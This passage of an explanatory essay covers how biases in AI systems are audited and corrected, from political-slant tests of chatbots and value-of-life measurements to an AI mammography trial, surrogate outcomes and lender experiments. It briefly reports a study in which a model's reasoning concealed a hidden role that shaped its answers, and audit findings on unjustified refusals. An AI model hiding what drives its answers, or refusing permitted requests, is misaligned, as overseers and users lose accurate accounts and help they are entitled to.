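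The four main models date from 2023 and 2024, and tests of newer models have not consistently shown the same split. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found biased answers in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. Larger models were usually less biased. Two of the hardest biases for models to resist were judging likelihood by resemblance, a bias in beliefs, and overweighting losses, a bias in preferences.

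Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that some newer models are no longer human-like even in their preferences. They gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent who always picks the highest average payoff. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1, while those of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 correlated at below 0.5. Describing the same gamble as a gain or a loss had little effect on the reasoning models' choices. Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference between the two groups, though the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles.

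That supports Ngo's argument that skills learned on tasks with quick feedback carry over to other tasks. But this training may also have changed the models' attitude to risk, which nobody can mark right or wrong. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $500 to a 60 percent chance of $1,000 gives up $100 on average and may have good reason to. Bini and colleagues' definition of rationality allows such caution, whereas Ge and colleagues' agent would always gamble.

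### Copying biases from descriptions of them

Models may acquire human biases by imitating accounts of what people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice does not show which currency people like, because they may have chosen the Tenits only to get the larger amount. Both models still tended to favour the currency people had chosen.

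In another experiment, the models read research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A ratio of 1 means that both count equally. GPT-4o's ratio was 1.09 when it read nothing, 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one that reported hardly any. Qwen's ratio changed much less. Papers that describe a bias as a mistake might help to spread it. However, the models had been told to use only the text provided, which partly explains why their answers followed its findings. The experiment also tested how models respond to text in a prompt, which may differ from how they learn in training.

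Imitation could produce a bias and missing feedback could leave it in place, so the two explanations are compatible. Instructions don't reliably remove such a bias. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like rational investors, rational answers to preference questions rose by only 4.3 percent. When the researchers added a summary of well-known human errors and told the models to avoid them, rational answers to three of the questions fell by about 29 percent.

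Such instructions can fail even for biases with computable right answers. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prompts designed to reduce bias made three models' errors of judgment slightly worse. Directly adjusting the internal activity of two of the models reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, but the researchers could choose the direction of the adjustment only because they knew which answers were biased.

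### Audits with matched prompts

Developers check for political slant much as researchers audit résumé screening. They send a model similar requests from opposing political sides, score the answers and look for differences. They can do this without knowing any outcome, as long as they have a standard of even-handedness.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

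- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for political bias than earlier models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is very biased. The earlier models' worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the models' objectivity most.

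OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of political responses could be biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for help defending a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for help defending a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether the tested model refused. The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5, and 66 for Llama 4.

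Anthropic tries to correct political slant without waiting for evidence that a slanted answer has harmed anyone. Since early 2024 it has trained models to match written character traits, one of which is to answer in a way that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative. It also asks for balance in Claude's system prompt, which it can change without retraining.

Models graded the answers in both tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of the even-handedness verdicts, compared with 85 percent for people in a similar test, but the two models could share a bias. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

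### What independent tests found

Outside researchers have generally found more slant than the developers did. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political questionnaires to 26 models and found that the models clustered strongly in the libertarian left. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test of several leading models on questionnaires for Danish election candidates. The researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and people should not use them for political advice.

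In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler differences by asking models to praise and criticise matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. Phan and most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In the paper's main example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and suggested narrower criticisms. Either answer might seem reasonable by itself.

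On their measure of whether a model used similar rhetoric for both sides, the leading models scored between 25 and 47 percent, far below the scores in Anthropic's test. Grok 4.3 scored lowest and Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest, so a developer's later model is not necessarily more balanced. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best score on the Center's political manipulation benchmark by August 2026.

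Another test, by the *Washington Post*, counted how often chatbots gave only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 did so in 80 percent of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 percent. Yet the two models scored similarly on balanced rhetoric in Phan and colleagues' test, at 38.0 and 40.5 percent.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the *Post*'s test and found that much of the result depended on the test's design. The *Post* had limited answers to 30 words and asked for simple language. Some questions also linked the right to positions that most Republicans reject, such as conquering new territory for resources.

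| Conditions | Left-only answers, GPT-5.5 | Left-only answers, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Washington Post*'s result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the *Post*'s writing instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions where at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Some slant remained. A model can present both sides and still consistently prefer one. Under a stricter scoring of the same answers, 67 percent of GPT-5.5's were at least slightly left of centre, compared with 16 percent of Claude's.

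### How models value lives

Researchers have also measured how models value different people's lives. They ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then calculate from its choices how many people in one group it treats as equal to one person in another. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* reports that in the best-known result, from a 2025 Center for AI Safety paper, GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life about as much as 20 American lives.

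In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (October 2025), Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models. Only Grok 4 Fast valued people of different races and sexes roughly equally. Arctotherium believed this was deliberate, since it matched Elon Musk's views. If so, Grok's developer had removed an inequality that other companies' models still had.

However, these ratios may not reflect stable values. When a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. When other researchers let it choose a neutral option, it consistently valued lives equally. A model that must choose may use nationality as a tie-breaker, and if it does so every time, it will appear to have a strong preference.

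The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The Center asks them to choose between prominent people, companies or countries, for example by saying which of two people they care about more. It presents each pair in both orders to cancel any tendency to pick the first option, but discards refusals. Because the questions are different, the dashboard cannot show whether newer models value lives more equally than GPT-4o did.

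Training can change these valuations. Before Phan and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, it valued every non-white racial group below white people. Afterwards, its valuations of all four groups were much closer to equal, although the training concerned political balance. Its valuations of political orientations, religions and public figures also became more equal.

### Correction towards a chosen standard

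Phan and colleagues' training is the clearest evidence here that correction does not require outcomes. It used only about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Qwen's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness

An answer midway between the examples received the highest balance score. This score was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer earned little even if it was balanced. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. Qwen's score for balanced rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model in the study, according to a different grader, GPT-5.5.

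Developers can correct a model's political slant without any outcome to check it against, which is a serious objection to any claim that biases last wherever outcomes are missing. They can test for slant in hours and then train against it, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether it was wrong about a group. Quick feedback still matters, but it can come from comparing the model's answers with a standard.

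As with résumé screening, an audit can help correct only the biases it tests for. OpenAI began with US English, Anthropic mainly tested US politics, and both used one short prompt per test, so their results reveal little about how models handle Danish pensions or long conversations. Matched prompts also miss any error that affects both answers equally. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically while accepting an assumption that both parties share or dismissing a view that neither holds.

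Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the remaining biases. In an experiment from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model answered political questions as a Democrat or a Republican, with instructions to hide the role. The role changed the model's answers, but the model never mentioned the role in its reasoning.

The choice of standard matters even more, because the tests reward different behaviour.

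| Test | What counts as balance |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | An objective answer, however slanted the question |
| Anthropic | Equally helpful answers to both sides |
| Phan and colleagues | Similar rhetoric for both sides, with few caveats |
| *Washington Post* | Arguments from both sides in each answer |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | A position near the centre of a questionnaire |

A model that adds caveats to every answer would do well on Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives but could lose marks for helpfulness in Phan and colleagues' test. Edwards (2025) argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that OpenAI's test does not match the company's promise of objectivity. None of the five faults the test measures concerns whether ChatGPT's claims are true.

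Training towards a poor standard can create a bias. Suppose that, on a scale from −5 (far left) to +5 (far right), the left-leaning example for a topic is at −3 and the right-leaning one is at +1. Training towards their midpoint, −1, would reward a slight left-wing slant as if it were perfect balance, and no later event would reveal the mistake.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, so the result depends on who chooses one. Users could be the ones to choose. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and more users trusted the answers when a prompt asked for neutrality. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, the company has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum.

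Governments can also set the standard. President Trump has ordered companies that do business with the US government to keep their chatbots free of political bias. But Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order's definition of bias appears to favour the government's own position on contentious issues, such as diversity programmes. A developer could correct its models to fit that definition as quickly as any other.

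### The factual parts of political questions

Many political questions are partly factual. Whether a country should raise tariffs depends on how they would affect prices and jobs, and on how to weigh higher prices against lost jobs. Outcome feedback can correct a model's estimates of these effects, but not how it weighs them. Correcting the estimates is slow because many other things also affect prices and jobs.

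Even-handedness can conflict with accuracy on factual questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* lists climate change, vaccines and tariffs as subjects where a model that reports the evidence may sound left-wing to Americans. An audit that required equally strong arguments for both sides would penalise that model for being accurate. But a developer who assumed that every slant reflected the evidence would miss actual biases.

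One reader of that analysis proposed testing evidence and moral arguments separately, to see whether a model follows evidence that favours the left as well as it follows evidence that favours the right. Forecasts could provide part of such a test. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance to each of 100 independent events that would support one party's claims, and only 50 happen. That gap is unlikely to be luck. If the model's forecasts of events that would support the other party show no such gap, its beliefs probably lean towards the first party. The test would work only for claims precise enough to be checked on a set date, and it would take years to cover the long-term effects that parties often argue about.

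## Breast screening: obtaining outcomes where they arrive slowly

Outcomes that take years to arrive can still help correct a model if somebody arranges to collect them. Researchers in southern Sweden collected such outcomes for an AI system that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. A missed cancer may be discovered only when a woman finds a lump a year or more later. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled about 106,000 women and followed them for two years to count such cases.

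### One reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report a trial that compared this practice with AI-supported reading. After each examination, software randomly assigned the images to one of the two methods. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. The radiologists could see the score and, from 8 upwards, marks on suspicious areas. They always made the final decision about whether to call a woman back for more tests.

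A single reader could have missed more cancers, so the team planned a safety check after 80,000 women. This check could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for standard reading.

Enrolment ran from April 2021 to December 2022. The team completed the safety check in September 2022 and published it in 2023. They published detection results for all the women in March 2025. The main result, the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman enrolled.

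### Fewer missed cancers, or chance

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The interval cancer numbers in the table are calculated from the published rates.

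| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and it correctly cleared the same share of healthy women, 98.5 percent. Its rate of interval cancers was also 12 percent lower, but chance could easily explain that difference. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a gap of 11, and random variation typically changes such a gap by about √(82 + 93), or 13. The trial would have needed about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true difference of this size.

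MASAI's main aim was to test whether AI-supported reading led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than standard reading. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial narrowly met its aim. This is good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without a large increase in missed cancers. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI had improved patients' outcomes, which the trial did not establish.

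The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent was statistically significant, but it came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its share would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4 percent. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the next two years. Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

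### Why interval cancers stand in for deaths

Breast screening aims to prevent deaths, but few women in any trial die of breast cancer within two years. Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025) note in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* that trials designed to measure deaths commonly need tens or hundreds of thousands of people and take one to two decades. The technology may be obsolete by the time the results arrive.

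Researchers therefore use interval cancers as a surrogate outcome for deaths. These cancers usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Between 20 and 30 percent of them show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so better reading could catch some of them sooner. *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* reports that, in randomised trials, low interval cancer rates predicted later falls in breast cancer deaths.

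The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable surrogate. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, warn that a test can find more early cancers without preventing any advanced cancers or deaths, if the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 68 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, and standard reading found 45. Hernström's team found no increase in the least aggressive kind, which is reassuring, but the trial has not yet shown how many of the extra cancers needed treatment.

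Even a good surrogate may misstate the size of an effect. Across 13 breast screening trials, Rebolj and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the effect on late-stage cancers and the effect on deaths, but IARC (2024), the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, found that screening reduced deaths by less than it reduced late-stage cancers. Surrogates can also underestimate the reduction in deaths. *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* used them to predict 10 to 11 percent fewer deaths after ten years in a UK trial. The trial's final results, published in 2020, showed a 25 percent reduction, though with a confidence interval from 3 to 42 percent.

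### A newer version before the final results

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, 13 months before the trial's main result. Some clinics may have kept the older version, but a hospital that bought the system after reading the trial could well have received a version the trial had not tested.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian examinations with known outcomes.

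| Examinations given the highest score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms at the original screening | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version was better on average at recognising cancers that radiologists had found, but no better at recognising those they had missed. For 11 cancers found at screening and 24 interval cancers, it also lowered the mammogram's score from 10. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist instead of two would have read each of those mammograms.

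The MASAI team stored its images so that researchers could test later versions of the AI against the same outcomes. This takes far less time than another trial, which makes it practical when the AI is updated often. But it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and an image containing a cancer that nobody had diagnosed by the end of the trial would still count as healthy.

### Random assignment and staggered introduction

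Employers and courts could collect outcomes as MASAI did, by randomly assigning cases to two ways of working and following both groups. The main drawbacks are the time and number of cases this requires, and the results may not apply elsewhere. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez pointed out that MASAI used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country.

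Organisations may also adopt a system before the evidence is ready. Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark had already done so, mainly because they were short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

An organisation that has decided to give everyone a new system can still randomise the order in which people get it, as Mexico did with its Progresa payments. The Gambia did this with a hepatitis B vaccine from 1986, when health teams in different areas began vaccinating infants at different times over four years. The vaccine was meant to prevent liver cancer, which usually takes decades to develop, but researchers could keep comparing the vaccinated and unvaccinated children after the vaccine had reached every area.

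A hiring or screening model is harder to study with a staggered rollout because people encounter it repeatedly. If one region starts using it a year after another, a woman in the second region may have her next mammogram read with AI before a cancer missed at her previous one appears. Slower outcomes require some regions to wait longer for the model. Staggering works best for outcomes that arrive within the waiting period, or for decisions that people face only once, such as a large loan.

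### Approving a few refused applicants

A lender can learn about the people it refuses by approving a few of them at random. Suppose a model predicts that 30 percent of 10,000 refused applicants would default. The lender approves 2 percent of them, which gives 200 outcomes. If 20 percent default, the standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The model's prediction is 10 points too high, more than three standard errors away, so luck is an unlikely explanation. When the lender retrains the model, it can count each of these borrowers fifty times, to represent the refused applicants it did not choose.

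The cost depends on what the lender finds. The table uses the earlier example, in which the lender earns £250 on each repaid loan and loses £1,000 on each default.

| True default rate | Result of the 200 loans | Profit available from the other 9,800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (the model was right) | £25,000 loss | None |
| 20% | Breaks even | None |
| 10% | £25,000 profit | £1.2 million |

£25,000 is a small price for a lender of this size to find out whether it is turning away £1.2 million. But if the true rate is 20 percent, the test exposes a serious error that the lender has no financial reason to correct.

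The lender loses money on the defaults at first, though it may recover it by charging other customers more. Borrowers who default are left with debts and damaged credit records. At a 20 percent default rate, 40 people would have avoided this if the lender had refused them.

Overall accuracy can also hide a bias against one group. If 1,000 of the refused applicants belong to a minority, approving 2 percent of them gives only 20 outcomes and a standard error of 8.9 points, too large to detect a 10-point error. The lender would have to approve a fifth of that group to measure its outcomes as precisely as those of all refused applicants. An exploration bonus would automatically direct more approvals to unfamiliar applicants, but a random sample is easier to interpret because it represents everyone the lender refused.

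Lenders have tried this. For *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman worked with a South African lender that approved randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected. The loans charged about 200 percent interest a year, yet borrowers were better off on average across a wide range of measures, and some evidence suggested the loans were profitable. The experiment covered only applicants just below the cut-off, so it couldn't show whether the lender was also wrong about those far below it.

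### Experiments on people who have not agreed

Random assignment treats people differently to learn something, so it needs a justification. The MASAI team told women about the trial in their screening invitations and let them opt out, but Sweden's ethics authority did not require written consent. By the time of the safety check, 127 of 80,160 women had opted out. Some of the others may not have read the information, so the low number of opt-outs is weak evidence that nearly everyone agreed. The stronger justification is that nobody knew which method was better, a radiologist read every mammogram, and the team was ready to stop the trial if detection fell too low.

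Another Swedish trial asked women for consent before randomizing them. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024) describes how researchers invited women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the highest 6.9 percent. Those who agreed all had the same chance of being randomly selected for an extra MRI scan. Explicit consent seems more important here, because the researchers already had reason to think these women were at higher risk, and some of them would not get a scan.

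Outcomes are harder to obtain ethically in bail cases. Jailing randomly chosen defendants to test a model's predictions would be indefensible, because they have not been convicted and would lose their freedom for the sake of better data. Randomly releasing people whom a judge would have jailed benefits the defendants but puts possible victims at risk without their consent. A court could limit the experiment to people accused of minor offences who narrowly missed release, but it would then learn nothing about other defendants.

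A less drastic option is to randomise the advice and leave the decision to the judge. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers led by Kosuke Imai randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk assessment. This design exposes nobody to a decision the judge thinks is wrong, but it produces few new outcomes if the judge ignores the advice, and none for defendants whom the judge would jail either way.

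Refusing to experiment also harms people. A court that jails some people unnecessarily will go on doing so, a screening programme that adopts AI without a trial will still expose women to the AI's mistakes, and nobody will be able to count the errors in either case.

### Combining early measurements

When a trial would take too long, researchers can use several early measurements to predict its eventual result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use old records to learn how the early measurements relate to the later outcome, then apply that relationship to a new experiment. In the simplest version,

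predicted long-term effect = *b*₁ × (effect on measure 1) + *b*₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

where each *b* comes from the old records. For example, suppose a new hiring model raises the share of recruits who stay six months by 5 percentage points and their first performance rating by 0.2 points. In past data, each percentage point of six-month retention went with 0.6 points of three-year retention, and each rating point with 10. The predicted gain in three-year retention is 0.6 × 5 + 10 × 0.2, or 5 percentage points.

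Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which had randomly assigned 5,445 people to take part or not. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the later results and tried to predict them with an index built from the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

| Early data used | Prediction if the early effect simply lasted | Prediction from the index |
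| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Eighteen months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Three years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With eighteen months of data, the index was nearly right, while the simple method's estimate was almost double the true figure because the programme's effect faded. The index was badly wrong with only three months of data. Nobody could have been sure that eighteen months was long enough without the nine-year results.

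The method relies on three assumptions:

- The new experiment compares similar groups.
- The programme affects the later outcome only through the early measurements.
- Those measurements predict the later outcome equally well in the old records and the new experiment.

In Riverside, a statistical test rejected the third assumption even with eighteen months of data, although the resulting error was small. The assumption could also fail for one group even if an index is accurate overall, much as the UK lender's short-run measure hid its examiners' bias against immigrants. Resolved short-range forecasts, another source of early feedback, have a similar weakness when used to judge long-range forecasts.

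Companies already use such indices. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index built from early data predicted an offer's effect on revenue over 18 months, while choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not clearly improve on existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked two-week predictions at Netflix against two-month results. Of the changes the index favoured, 79 percent were clear successes after two months, but the index missed 35 percent of all clear successes.

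### When the surrogate becomes the target

A surrogate is most reliable before anyone tries to improve its value. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from online platforms and universities know about predicting long-term effects. One participant described a company finding that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, 7-day activity will rise, but it may no longer predict 60-day activity.

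Facebook gave a randomly chosen group of users a feed with fewer filters against clickbait and other poor content. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active. A model trained to maximise activity in the first month would have learned to show people more clickbait.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most of the experts had rarely seen a short-term effect in the opposite direction to the long-term one, and thought reversals were overrepresented in published work because they make interesting papers. Reversals often involved the quality of content, which users may take a long time to judge. Even the long-term outcomes that these companies measure, such as activity and revenue, are surrogates for whether a product is good for its users.

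Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. A company doesn't need to run one for every change, but it needs some to check whether its surrogate still works. Screening programmes need them too. If hospitals chose AI systems by how many cancers they found, suppliers would have reason to make the systems flag more harmless cancers, and programmes would have to count interval cancers and deaths to learn whether women had benefited.

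### Follow-up after release

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on how their devices perform once customers are using them. For all but the lowest-risk devices, manufacturers must also update a safety report at least every two years. These rules cover AI software that reads mammograms.

The EU's AI Act adds similar duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, hiring and lending. Suppliers must monitor a system's performance throughout its lifetime and report serious incidents. The duties for AI in medical devices were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. It also proposed moving the start for hiring and lending systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

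A duty to monitor does not by itself provide outcome data. Larsen and colleagues could compare two versions of Transpara because Norway records screenings and later cancers in a national registry. A supplier whose customers have no such records might see only complaints and obvious failures. Incident reports can also miss errors, because someone must recognise a mistake before reporting it. A hospital may never connect a woman's cancer with a mammogram that an AI system scored as low-risk two years earlier, and a lender has no incident to report when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

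Regulators could close part of this gap by requiring suppliers to state, before they sell a system, which outcomes they will collect, for whom and by when. For a mammography system, the plan could include matching every score with the cancer registry two years later and repeating the analysis on stored images after each update. For a lending model, the plan would have to include a random sample of refused applicants, which the AI Act does not require.
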